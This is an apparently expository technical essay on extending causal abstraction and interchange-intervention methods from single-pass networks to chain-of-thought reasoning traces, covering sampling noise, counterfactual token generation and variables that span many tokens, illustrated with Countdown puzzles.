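# Causal abstraction for reasoning strategies that unfold across chain-of-thought tokens

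## Causal abstraction and the problem that long reasoning poses

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple procedure correctly describes what goes on inside a complicated system. Researchers use it to test claims about neural networks, such as "this network adds the first two numbers before it adds the third". They change a value inside the network, make the matching change in the procedure, and check whether the two still give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the theory, lists weather patterns, human brains and batteries among the other systems scientists have analysed with it.

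Researchers developed the test mainly on networks that produce an answer in one pass. But the strongest language models now write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and a procedure such as "try something, check it, try something else" runs across all of that reasoning.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model, as Geiger and colleagues define it, consists of variables and a mechanism for each one. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Variables that depend on no others are inputs, those that no others depend on are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. If there are no loops, the inputs and mechanisms determine the value of every variable.

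A procedure for adding three numbers, a, b and c, can be written as a causal model. It has three inputs, an intermediate variable S with the mechanism S = a + b, and an output O with the mechanism O = S + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and O is 6. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units hold while it processes an input, and its weights determine the mechanisms. The network is the low-level model, with thousands or millions of variables that mean nothing to a reader, and the procedure is the high-level model, with a few meaningful ones.

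An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the mechanism with a constant. If S is set to 9, O is 9 + c regardless of a and b. The theory needs interventions because outputs alone cannot distinguish procedures that compute the same function. Adding b and c first gives the same total on every input as adding a and b first, so the two can be told apart only by changing an intermediate value.

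### Alignment and abstraction

Comparing a network with a procedure requires a mapping between them, called an alignment. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables and a function that computes that variable's value from the group. Low-level variables with no counterpart go into a leftover group, which the high-level model omits.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their procedure takes four bits, computes whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two results agree. The procedure has seven variables, while their network has thirteen. The result for the first pair corresponds to two hidden units, and the reading function checks whether their activations are equal. Another row of four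 hidden units corresponds to nothing in the procedure.

The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model L, under a given alignment, if this equation holds for every intervention i that sets whole aligned groups:

τ(L run with i) = H run with ω(i)

The alignment supplies τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of the procedure, and ω, which translates an intervention on the network into one on the procedure. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and then running the procedure. This requirement is much stronger than equal outputs because it covers what would happen under changes that never occur in ordinary use.

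### One swap, worked through

An experimenter could set an activation to any real number, but most such values never arise when the network runs, so the network's response to them may tell us little about how it normally works. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) therefore uses interchange interventions, which set part of a run on one input (the base) to the value it takes in a run on another input (the source). Many researchers call this activation patching. Geiger's talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* contrasts it with activation steering and random perturbation, neither of which is limited to values that real inputs produce.

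In their adder example, the base input is (1, 2, 3), with the sum 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with the sum 15. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and stores the result at a particular place. In the procedure, replacing the base value of S = a + b with its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter runs the source input and records the activations at the suspected place, then runs the base input, replaces the activations there with the recorded ones, and lets the computation finish. If the network outputs 12, the result matches the prediction.

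A single match is weak evidence, and with these particular numbers it is weaker than it looks. The source exceeds the base by 3 in every position, so swapping the sum of any two numbers adds 6 to the total. A less regular source, such as (4, 7, 9), pulls the hypotheses apart:

| What the swapped place carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
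| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| the full sum | 15 | 20 |
| nothing that later steps use | 6 | 6 |

Say the network outputs 14 after the second swap. Of the hypotheses in the table, only the one about a + b predicted that.

Experimenters run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same output. A perfect abstraction scores 100%. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

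This method adds a causal test to what older methods offer. Probing, a common alternative, trains a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations. Geiger and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. A swap succeeds only if the output changes as predicted, which requires the network to use the information. They then applied the test to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences dense with negations and words like "every" and "some". The network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88% right and partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure. The weaker network, which got 46% right, showed no such structure.

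Partial matches are the usual result. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the adding experiment on a real language model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. The activations held the three numbers separately through layer 4 and only their total by layer 11. In between, the hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers first was more accurate than the hypotheses that start with another pair. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes the second number it has access to the first but not the third. Even so, that hypothesis was only partly accurate. Only the hypothesis that the swapped activations carry the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, and it doesn't specify the order of addition.

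Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network does not move through its stages in sharp steps, and that a given layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore let the high-level model use one procedure for some inputs and another for the rest. On a second task, evaluating logical formulas, one such combination accounted perfectly for 75% of the inputs, while each of its component models accounted for at most half. Reasoning models also have more than one way to solve a problem, so a description that changes with the input seems likely to matter for them too.

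### Distributed alignment search

The adder example assumed that a + b has a set of neurons to itself. In trained networks, a neuron often helps store several quantities at once, and swapping neurons then gives misleading failures. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this happens in a two-neuron network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), and it answers "true" when its two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8. Suppose an experimenter replaces the first activation in the run on (0, 1) with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. The procedure, with p switched to true, predicts "true", but the network adds 0.60 and 0.94, falls short of 1.8, and answers "false". If the experimenter first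 rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the original rotation gives a sum of 1.88, so the network answers "true". The procedure does describe the network correctly, and the first swap failed only because each neuron mixes both inputs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the right axes automatically. It starts from an arbitrary rotation of the activations, performs swaps in the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's output after each swap with the high-level model's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation in small steps to reduce the disagreement, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed. This yields a subspace, or set of directions in activation space, that carries the variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural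 networks* (2025) explains that information the high-level model doesn't use goes into a remaining subspace, which the swaps leave unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the task with two pairs (are both pairs equal, or both unequal?) and tested whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate values. A brute-force search over groups of neurons found an alignment with an IIA of 0.60, while DAS found one with an IIA of 1.00. The original method required the experimenter to choose the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns the size too, and applies it to Alpaca, a much larger language model. A search this flexible can also find alignments that reveal less about the network than they seem to, but no better basic experiment has replaced the swap.

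### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the whole network runs once over the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. All the methods described so far analyze the computation within a single run, but a reasoning model makes thousands of runs per answer.

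A model's chain of thought, or trace, tends to contain false starts, recalculations and changes of plan. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark the points where a model reconsiders. Sometimes a trace does not show how the model got its answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a case in which a model, asked to reach 406 from four numbers, wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406 as its entire reasoning, although the expression equals 504. Even in more orderly traces, the written steps may or may not be the ones that produced the answer.

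The training explains why nobody knows in advance what strategy a trace will follow. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a method that many later studies copy. For each question, the model generates 16 outputs. Each output receives one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but nothing scores the reasoning itself. The group's average reward is then subtracted from each output's reward, and the result is divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format, each correct output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weights are then updated to make outputs like the correct ones more probable and outputs like the wrong ones less probable.

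DeepSeek-AI first trained R1-Zero with this signal alone, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and partway through training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists the further stages used for the released R1: initial training on example traces, a reward for keeping to one language, and a second round of reinforcement learning aimed at human preferences. In R1-Zero, at least, any strategy arose through training, and there is no source code that describes it, so claims about the strategy need to be tested.

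### What changes when the procedure is spread over a trace

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to hit a target. Let the numbers be 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26. A reasoning model might write:

3+5=8, 8×7=56, no; 3×7=21, 21+5=26, yes

It then answers 3×7+5. Real traces can look much like this. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Countdown with DeepSeek's recipe, and its output settled into a fixed format. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it wrote four failed attempts, each marked "(not 28)", and then 40 × 14 / 20, marked "(this works)".

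In the adder, a + b existed only as activations inside a single pass, whereas here the model computes 8, writes the token "8", and reads it back from the text in later passes. The written token and the activations around it can both carry the value, and the values they carry can differ. The first failed attempt in the trace from Lee and colleagues gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10, when the correct result is 6. The verdict "(not 28)" is right for both numbers, so one cannot tell from the text alone whether the model compared the target with the written −10 or with some better internal estimate. An experimenter who wants to swap "the result of the first attempt" must therefore choose whether to change the token, the activations or both, and this choice may affect the experiment's result.

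The number of steps is not fixed either. On another try, the same model may find 3×7+5 immediately, leaving no second attempt to swap in or out. When there is a second attempt, it may begin at the twentieth token in one trace and the four-hundredth in another, so an alignment cannot just specify a position, as it could for the adder. The theory can handle procedures of variable length. Geiger and colleagues represent bubble sort, which passes over a list repeatedly until it is sorted, as a causal model with infinitely many variables, and they assign a blank value to those a particular list does not need. But they defined those variables themselves, whereas researchers studying a reasoning trace have to find them.

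Random sampling is another problem. The equation for constructive abstraction compares one result with another, and Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave out probability because the networks they have in mind are deterministic. A single pass of a language model is deterministic too, but a trace is not, because each of its tokens is sampled. Two runs of the Countdown example with no intervention may differ from the first attempt onwards. If the answer changes after a swap, either the swap or the sampling may have caused the change. The experimenter therefore has to compare distributions of answers or hold the random numbers fixed.

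The trace is interesting for its procedure, which is to propose a combination, check it, and propose another if the check fails. This procedure is not located at any single position. The token "no" records the result of one check, but no token records the rule that a failed check leads to a new attempt. That rule is visible only in how one part of the trace follows another. Even the checks can go unwritten. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) observed a model learning Countdown by reinforcement learning. For a while it wrote out its checks, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it listed candidates without comment until it reached one that worked. Something must still have distinguished the right candidate from the wrong ones, but no words in the trace recorded the check.

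These problems arise even in a simple swap. If the trace above is the base and the experimenter replaces the verdict "no" after 56 with a "yes" from a run where the attempt succeeded, the proposed procedure predicts that the model will stop and answer (3+5)×7. The model may do that, or it may write "yes", add that 56 is not 26 after all, and go on to find the right answer. In the second case, the experimenter may have swapped the wrong thing, or the model may check its work a second time, which the procedure leaves out, and one trace is not enough to tell which.

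It is an open question whether the test that works for a + b can also work for long chains of thought. Answering it requires working out what counts as a variable when its values are spread across a text, which changes to a partly written trace correspond to a change in the procedure, and how much agreement, over how many samples, is enough to conclude that a reasoning model follows a particular strategy.

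## Writing a whole generated trace as one causal model

The test compares two causal models, so an experimenter must write a reasoning trace as a causal model before applying the test to it. That model must cover every pass of the network, the tokens that link the passes, and the random draws that selected those tokens.

### Variables and mechanisms

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, describes a language model as a causal model over tokens. Its inputs are the prompt tokens and one random number r_t for each generated token, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each generated token then has this mechanism:

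w_t = Sample(P(· | w_1 … w_{t−1}), r_t)

P(· | w_1 … w_{t−1}) is the network's next-token probabilities, and Sample is a fixed rule that turns those probabilities and a random number into one token. Because the random numbers are inputs, everything else is deterministic, so the same prompt with the same random numbers always yields the same trace.

Simmons treats the network as a single function from text to probabilities. To include its activations, one has to unpack that function using the definition of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Write h(t, l) for the activations at position t in the text and layer l of the network, which has L layers. The mechanisms are:

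- h(t, 0) = Embed(w_t), which looks up a stored list of numbers for the token
- h(t, l) = Layer_l(h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1)), for each layer l from 1 to L
- P(· | w_1 … w_t) = Output(h(t, L))
- w_{t+1} = Sample(P(· | w_1 … w_t), r_{t+1})

In the second line, a component called attention lets each position read the activations of earlier positions, but not later ones, at the layer below. The network may run over the whole text again for each new token, but it computes the same values for the old positions every time, so one variable per position and layer is enough. Most programs avoid this repetition by storing what attention needs from earlier positions. Overriding h(t, l) in this model therefore changes what all later passes read, unlike an edit that lasts for only one pass.

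The causal model is large. A 10,000-token trace from a network with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer per token has about 1.3 billion activation values.

Many programs also adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, for example by keeping only the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling). In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat such adjustments as part of the network's deterministic computation. This makes the sampling settings part of the low-level model, so results under one setting may not hold under another.

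### Two routes from an earlier step to a later one

In the Countdown trace "3+5=8, 8×7=56", the network computes the first sum at the position of the "=" sign. The later multiplication can use the result from the token "8" or, through attention, from the activations at the "=" sign.

Through attention, later positions can read a value only in layers above the one where it was computed. Suppose the network has 32 layers and the sum first appears in layer 20 at the "=" sign. Later positions can read it from layer 21 onwards, which leaves 12 layers for the multiplication. If the sum appears only in layer 32, no later activation can read it, and it can affect only the probabilities of the next token. Once the sampler has drawn the "8", however, that token enters at layer 0 and all 32 layers can process it.

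A result from the last layers can therefore re-enter the early layers only through a token, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the network has layers must pass through the text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations at a single position and layer are thousands of numbers. Attention can carry much more than a token, as long as the later computation fits into the remaining layers.

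If an experimenter changes the written "8" to "9", the activations at the "=" sign don't change, because they come before the edit. Later positions can then draw on both the 9 in the text and the 8 in those activations. If the model still writes "8×7=56", it may have used the first result by taking it from the activations.

A model that contains only tokens cannot represent this difference. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, it is a marginalization of the full model, because it drops some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Dropping the activations loses nothing if every intervention edits the text, since the tokens determine the activations, but it rules out interventions that change an activation without editing the text.

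### Handling the sampling noise

Greedy decoding avoids the noise by always choosing the most likely token. Each intervention then has exactly one result, but the experimenter is studying a process the model may never run in normal use. Simmons gives the example of a language model that simulates a coin, with a probability of 0.51 for "Heads" and 0.49 for "Tails". The coin is almost fair under normal sampling, but greedy decoding gives "Heads" every time. A reasoning model that tries one opening move 51% of the time and another 49% of the time would likewise seem to have a single strategy. DeepSeek's training also rewarded sampled outputs, so it produced strategies for a model that samples.

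A more faithful option is to reuse the noise. The experimenter records the random numbers from the original run, makes the intervention, and generates the rest of the trace with the same numbers. In causal theory, the result is a counterfactual, which is what this particular run would have produced if one thing had been different. Drawing fresh numbers after the intervention instead shows what the changed model tends to produce.

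Reusing the same random seed, the number that starts off a random number generator, is not enough to give each later position the random number it had in the original run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that answers "My favorite color is blue" and then continues. If each word is one token, the original run uses five random numbers to produce that sentence and the sixth for the next token. If the experimenter changes "blue" to "purple", feeds the text back in and restarts with the same seed, the next token gets the first random number instead. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the generator's internal state at every step, which takes little memory, and recreating the right numbers from it.

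They tried this on a short story about a sea captain called Lyra, written by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model. When they renamed her Maeve and drew fresh noise, the story took a different course after a few tokens. When they renamed her but kept the original noise, the next sentence and the start of the one after it stayed the same, apart from her name. But the ending changed from Lyra losing everyone she loves to Maeve getting her lost sailor back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

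Reusing the noise thus removes one source of variation, but the two texts still soon diverge. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this drift after several kinds of change to a model. The most precise was an edit to GPT2-XL, an older language model, meant to change one fact, such as the city where the Louvre stands. They had the original model continue random Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre by at most 25 tokens, then regenerated the continuations with the edited model and matching noise. The two versions still differed by 10–15% in normalized edit distance, which measures how much of one text must change to produce the other. Reasoning traces can be hundreds of times longer. An intervention that adds even one token also shifts all the noise that follows, so each random number is applied at a different point in the reasoning.

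Ravfogel and colleagues show how to infer the noise from the text and the network's probabilities when nobody recorded it. Their method samples from the noise values that would have produced the observed tokens, so it gives a range of possible counterfactuals.

The remaining option is to generate many traces with fresh noise, with and without the intervention, and compare how often each outcome occurs. This requires no assumptions about the sampler but needs many runs. If a model answers correctly about half the time, 100 traces per condition give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the difference in accuracy.

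Comparing groups can also hide changes in individual cases. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 generate census records and found identical median incomes for men and women. They then changed the sex in each record and regenerated the text after it with the original noise. For most men the income stayed the same or fell, and for most women it stayed the same or rose. In a reasoning experiment, an intervention could make half the right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right without changing overall accuracy.

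### Two samplers that agree on everything except counterfactuals

The result of reusing the noise depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. Inverse-CDF sampling divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the noise value r. Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate noise value from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Each Gumbel value can be generated by drawing v uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln v). Both samplers select every token with exactly the probability the network gives it.

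Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of three tokens, A, B and C, from (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) to (0.10, 0.35, 0.55). The original run drew B under both samplers, one using r = 0.48 and the other using the Gumbel noise listed below.

| Token | Probability | Stretch of the line | Gumbel noise | Gumbel-max total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0–0.20 → 0–0.10 | 0.10 | −1.51 → −2.20 |
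| B | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.20–0.50 → 0.10–0.45 | 1.20 | 0.00 → 0.15 |
| C | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.50–1 → 0.45–1 | 0.50 | −0.19 → −0.10 |

With inverse-CDF sampling, 0.48 falls in B's interval before the intervention and in C's afterwards, so the token switches from B to C. Yet B's probability rose by a factor of 1.17 and C's by only 1.10. The token switched only because A's interval shrank, which shifted the other intervals to the left. If the vocabulary listed the tokens in the order B, A, C, B's interval would grow from 0–0.30 to 0–0.35, and every r that gave B before would still give B. The order of a vocabulary is arbitrary, so a conclusion about a model's reasoning should not depend on it.

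Gumbel-max sampling keeps B here, and would do so for any noise that had originally selected B. B's total rises by ln 1.17, C's rises by only ln 1.10, and A's falls, so neither can overtake B. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. It means the sampler switches to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. They compared the two samplers on Llama 3 by replacing one token in each of many answers and regenerating the rest. With both samplers, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than drawing fresh noise did, and Gumbel-max kept it closest.

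Experiments on the outputs cannot show which sampler is "right", because the two give the same probabilities with or without interventions. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with an assumption from the psychology of choice. They assume that each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution, and that the option with the highest total is chosen. Under that assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. Without it, other samplers are also counterfactually stable and can give different counterfactuals. Top-k sampling can lose the guarantee of counterfactual stability, although Chatzi and colleagues found that reusing noise still kept texts closer together under top-k. For experiments on reasoning, a practical approach is to use a Gumbel-max sampler, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and check whether the conclusions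 hold with a different counterfactually stable sampler.

Reused noise also favors the original outcome. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model actually produced. In the example, a run that drew B always keeps B after the intervention, while a fresh draw gives B only 35% of the time. An intervention can therefore look weaker with reused noise than with fresh noise, and rates from the two methods are not comparable.

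### Traces of different lengths

A causal model needs a set of variables fixed in advance, but a trace's length isn't known until it ends. One solution, used by Simmons and by Chatzi and colleagues, is padding. The model has a token variable for every position up to some maximum, and each variable after the stop token takes an empty value. This keeps the model finite, and any function that computes a high-level variable from the trace always has the same number of arguments.

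The maximum can affect the results, though. If an intervention makes the network check its work three more times, the answer may fall beyond the last position, and the experimenter would record a missing answer where a causal model with more positions would have included a correct one. Setting the maximum to the longest text the network can process avoids any cut-off that the real system does not have. Simmons notes that this length can be a million tokens or more, with almost all positions empty in a typical trace.

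Ravfogel and colleagues instead allow infinitely many variables, with one set for each possible position. Such a model could have no solution, or several. They rule this out by requiring that no chain of causes runs backwards forever. Each token then depends on a finite history starting at the prompt, and the prompt and noise determine all the values in order. This version suits claims about procedures with no built-in limit, such as "keep proposing candidates until one works". It also fits the framework of Geiger and colleagues, as their bubble sort example shows, provided that each intervention fixes a finite number of variables. If a trace ends before the maximum length both with and without the intervention, the padded and infinite models give the same results.

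### Which form of abstraction fits

Under greedy decoding, constructive abstraction applies as it stands. The low-level model is deterministic, and its only inputs are the prompt tokens.

With recorded noise, the language model is still deterministic, but the random numbers are now inputs too. They help determine which combination it proposes first, which the high-level model "propose a combination and check it" leaves open. The high-level model therefore needs an input that fixes the order of proposals, or it must predict only things that do not depend on the order, such as whether the language model stops after a successful check.

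Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, provide a definition with room for such an input. They call a complete setting of a model's inputs a context, which for a trace means the prompt and all the random numbers. Alongside τ for states and ω for interventions, they use a map τ_U that translates contexts. For every context u and every allowed intervention i, they require:

τ(L run in context u with i) = H run in context τ_U(u) with ω(i)

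The match has to hold separately for each prompt and each draw of the noise. The choice of τ_U also needs care. If it lets the high-level context contain the whole trace and all its possible continuations, almost any procedure can pass, because the context already contains the behavior that the procedure was supposed to explain.

Exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017 and Beckers and Halpern restate, is the suitable notion for fresh noise. It includes probability, which Geiger and colleagues leave out. For each allowed intervention, the low-level model's outcome distribution, translated by τ, must equal the high-level model's distribution. Simmons uses a related condition and adds an approximate version, which requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay below a chosen threshold. His coin example involves no interventions, so it tests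 whether the outputs have the right frequencies but not how the model produces them.

Agreement between distributions can be very weak evidence. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models, each of which counts as an exact transformation of the other. Each model has a single context with probability 1, the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and τ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. A study that tries a few edits on a handful of prompts has a similar weakness, because it leaves the high-level model unconstrained for almost all other edits and prompts.

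To fix this, they require a match under every distribution over low-level contexts, including those that put all the weight on one prompt and one sequence of random numbers. They prove that this requirement holds exactly when some map τ_U satisfies the equation above. A procedure that matches in each context therefore also matches in distribution, once τ_U has translated the probabilities of the contexts. But a match under the model's usual sampling distribution does not imply a match in each context, however many traces the experimenter collects.

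## High-level variables that extend over many tokens

For the adder, the translation τ from low-level states to high-level ones could read a + b from a fixed place in the network, but for a reasoning trace it has to locate a variable such as "the value of the first attempt" in text whose wording and length change from run to run.

### The Countdown procedure as a causal model

In the Countdown example, the numbers were 3, 5 and 7, the target was 26, and the trace was "3+5=8, 8×7=56, no; 3×7=21, 21+5=26, yes". The procedure that this text suggests has three inputs: the numbers, the target T, and an order R in which candidates come up. R stands in for the part of the sampling noise that decides what the model proposes. Each attempt k has a candidate C_k (a complete expression such as (3+5)×7), a value V_k and a verdict F_k, and the whole trace has one answer A. The mechanisms are:

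- C_1 = the first candidate in R
- C_k = the candidate that follows C_{k−1} in R if F_{k−1} is "no", and blank otherwise (for k > 1)
- V_k = the value of the expression C_k
- F_k = "yes" if V_k = T, and "no" otherwise
- A = the candidate whose verdict is "yes"

V_k and F_k are blank whenever C_k is. The partial result 3+5=8 has no variable of its own, because this procedure treats each candidate as a unit.

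Suppose an experimenter sets V_1 to 26. The verdict F_1 becomes "yes", C_2 becomes blank, and the answer is (3+5)×7. The procedure thus predicts that the model will give a wrong answer and never write its second candidate. Other interventions lead to other predictions:

| Intervention | V_1 | F_1 | C_2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56 | no | 3×7+5 | 3×7+5 |
| set V_1 to 26 | 26 | yes | blank | (3+5)×7 |
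| set F_1 to "yes" | 56 | yes | blank | (3+5)×7 |
| set V_1 to 12 | 12 | no | 3×7+5 | 3×7+5 |
| set C_1 to 3×7+5 | 26 | yes | blank | 3×7+5 |

Setting V_1 to 12 should not affect anything after the value. A model that searches for larger results after a low one would violate this prediction. Setting C_1 to the correct solution only shortens the search, without changing the answer. If the experimenter scores only final answers, a network unaffected by this intervention will still count as a match, so the comparison has to include the intermediate variables.

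Apart from the starting rule for C_1, the same mechanisms apply to every attempt. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026) study causal models built this way in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*. A single set of mechanisms computes each variable's next value from the previous values. An intervention overrides a variable at a chosen step only, after which the ordinary mechanism resumes. They prove that such models, with countably infinitely many variables, can simulate any Turing machine. A high-level model of this kind therefore exists for any procedure that a computer can run, so writing one down is no evidence that a network follows it.

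Gladyshev and colleagues also describe a stronger intervention that rewrites a mechanism from some step onwards. If a mechanism always produces 1, ordinary interventions can force a 0 at any finite number of steps, but only a rewritten mechanism can produce 0 forever. In the Countdown procedure, setting F_1 to "yes" changes one verdict, whereas replacing "after a failed check, propose another candidate" with "after a failed check, give up" changes the strategy.

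It is a hypothesis that the network follows the same rule for every attempt. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) calls a process causally stationary if the same causal relations hold at every point in time. A language model uses the same weights at every position, but its attention covers more text as the trace grows, so it may check its fifth attempt less reliably than its first. Experimenters can test for this by making the same kind of swap at several values of k and reporting the accuracy for each, since a pooled average could hide the fact that the rule holds only early in the trace.

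### Position, event or whole trace

An experimenter who indexes variables by position treats each token, or each sentence, as a variable. The alignment is then trivial, since the fifth sentence is always the fifth sentence, but the variables have no stable meaning. Compare the example trace (run A) with another possible trace for the same puzzle (run B), both split at the commas and semicolons:

| Piece | Run A | Role in run A | Run B | Role in run B |
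|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3+5=8 | start of attempt 1 | 3+5+7=15 | gives V_1 |
| 2 | 8×7=56 | gives V_1 | no | F_1 |
| 3 | no | F_1 | 3×5=15 | start of attempt 2 |
| 4 | 3×7=21 | start of attempt 2 | 15+7=22 | gives V_2 |
| 5 | 21+5=26 | gives V_2 | no | F_2 |
| 6 | yes | F_2 | 3×7=21 | start of attempt 3 |

The second piece is a calculation in run A and a verdict in run B. Replacing A's second piece with B's would produce "3+5=8, no, no", which does not match any intervention on the procedure.

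Indexing by event gives the variables C_k, V_k and F_k. These mean the same thing in every run and can share a mechanism, but τ has to locate them in the text.

Other hypotheses concern something that lasts for much of the trace, such as a plan to multiply before adding. The simplest way to represent a plan is with one variable P that has a single value for the whole trace, but P has no clear value if the model drops the plan halfway through. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) raises a similar problem with variables that aggregate over time, such as inflation, rainfall and clinical depression, and argues that a variable's definition should include time explicitly. A medical example in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) shows why. A treatment works only if the patient receives it on two consecutive days,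 so knowing that the patient had two doses is not enough to tell whether they recover.

The plan can instead be represented by one variable per attempt, P_k, which copies P_{k−1} unless something makes the model change its plan. This separates two interventions that would be indistinguishable with a single P. Setting P_1 gives the model a plan it may later abandon, while setting every P_k forces it to keep the plan to the end.

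For time series, *CausalCompass* (2026) distinguishes two graphs with these levels of detail: a window graph, with a node for each variable at each time, and a summary graph, with one node for each variable's entire history. A summary graph has an arrow between two variables if one influences the other at any time and after any delay. The summary graph for Countdown contains the loop C → V → F → C, but it does not show whether a verdict affects only the next candidate or all later ones.

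### Why a fixed alignment fails

Event variables cannot have the fixed, separate sets of low-level variables that constructive abstraction requires. In the table above, τ must use the second piece to determine V_1 in run A and F_1 in run B, so that piece would have to belong to both sets, and enlarging the sets would only increase the overlap.

An intervention can also move the boundaries within a single run. If the experimenter sets V_1 to 26 and the model behaves as predicted, the answer comes right after the first verdict, in positions that held the second attempt before the intervention. This happens even with the same prompt and sampling noise.

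A different kind of overlap occurs when the same tokens carry two variables. The "3×7" that opens the second attempt in run A is part of the candidate C_2. It may also be the only sign that the model has switched from adding first to multiplying first. If so, τ must also use these tokens to determine P_2.

Beckers and Halpern define weaker notions of abstraction that allow such overlaps. In a τ-abstraction, the map τ may compute each high-level variable from any of the low-level variables, and it also determines which interventions correspond. Fixing some low-level variables counts as setting a high-level variable Y to y only if τ maps the low-level states that remain possible onto exactly the high-level states where Y is y. The two models must then give matching results under a chosen set of allowed interventions. A strong abstraction must also have a low-level counterpart for every high-level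 intervention, and a constructive abstraction must, in addition, compute each high-level variable from its own separate set of low-level variables.

One of Beckers and Halpern's examples derives an object's kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh from its velocity v, height h and mass m. Fixing the mass alone changes the energies of any actual object, but it still leaves every combination of the two energies possible, so under the rule above it should count as doing nothing. Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

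In another example, the low-level model is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. No intervention can set one count and leave the other entirely free, so the allowed interventions set both at once. A plan and a candidate that share tokens pose the same problem. Replacing "3×7" with "3+7" changes both, so the experimenter cannot attribute the result to either one.

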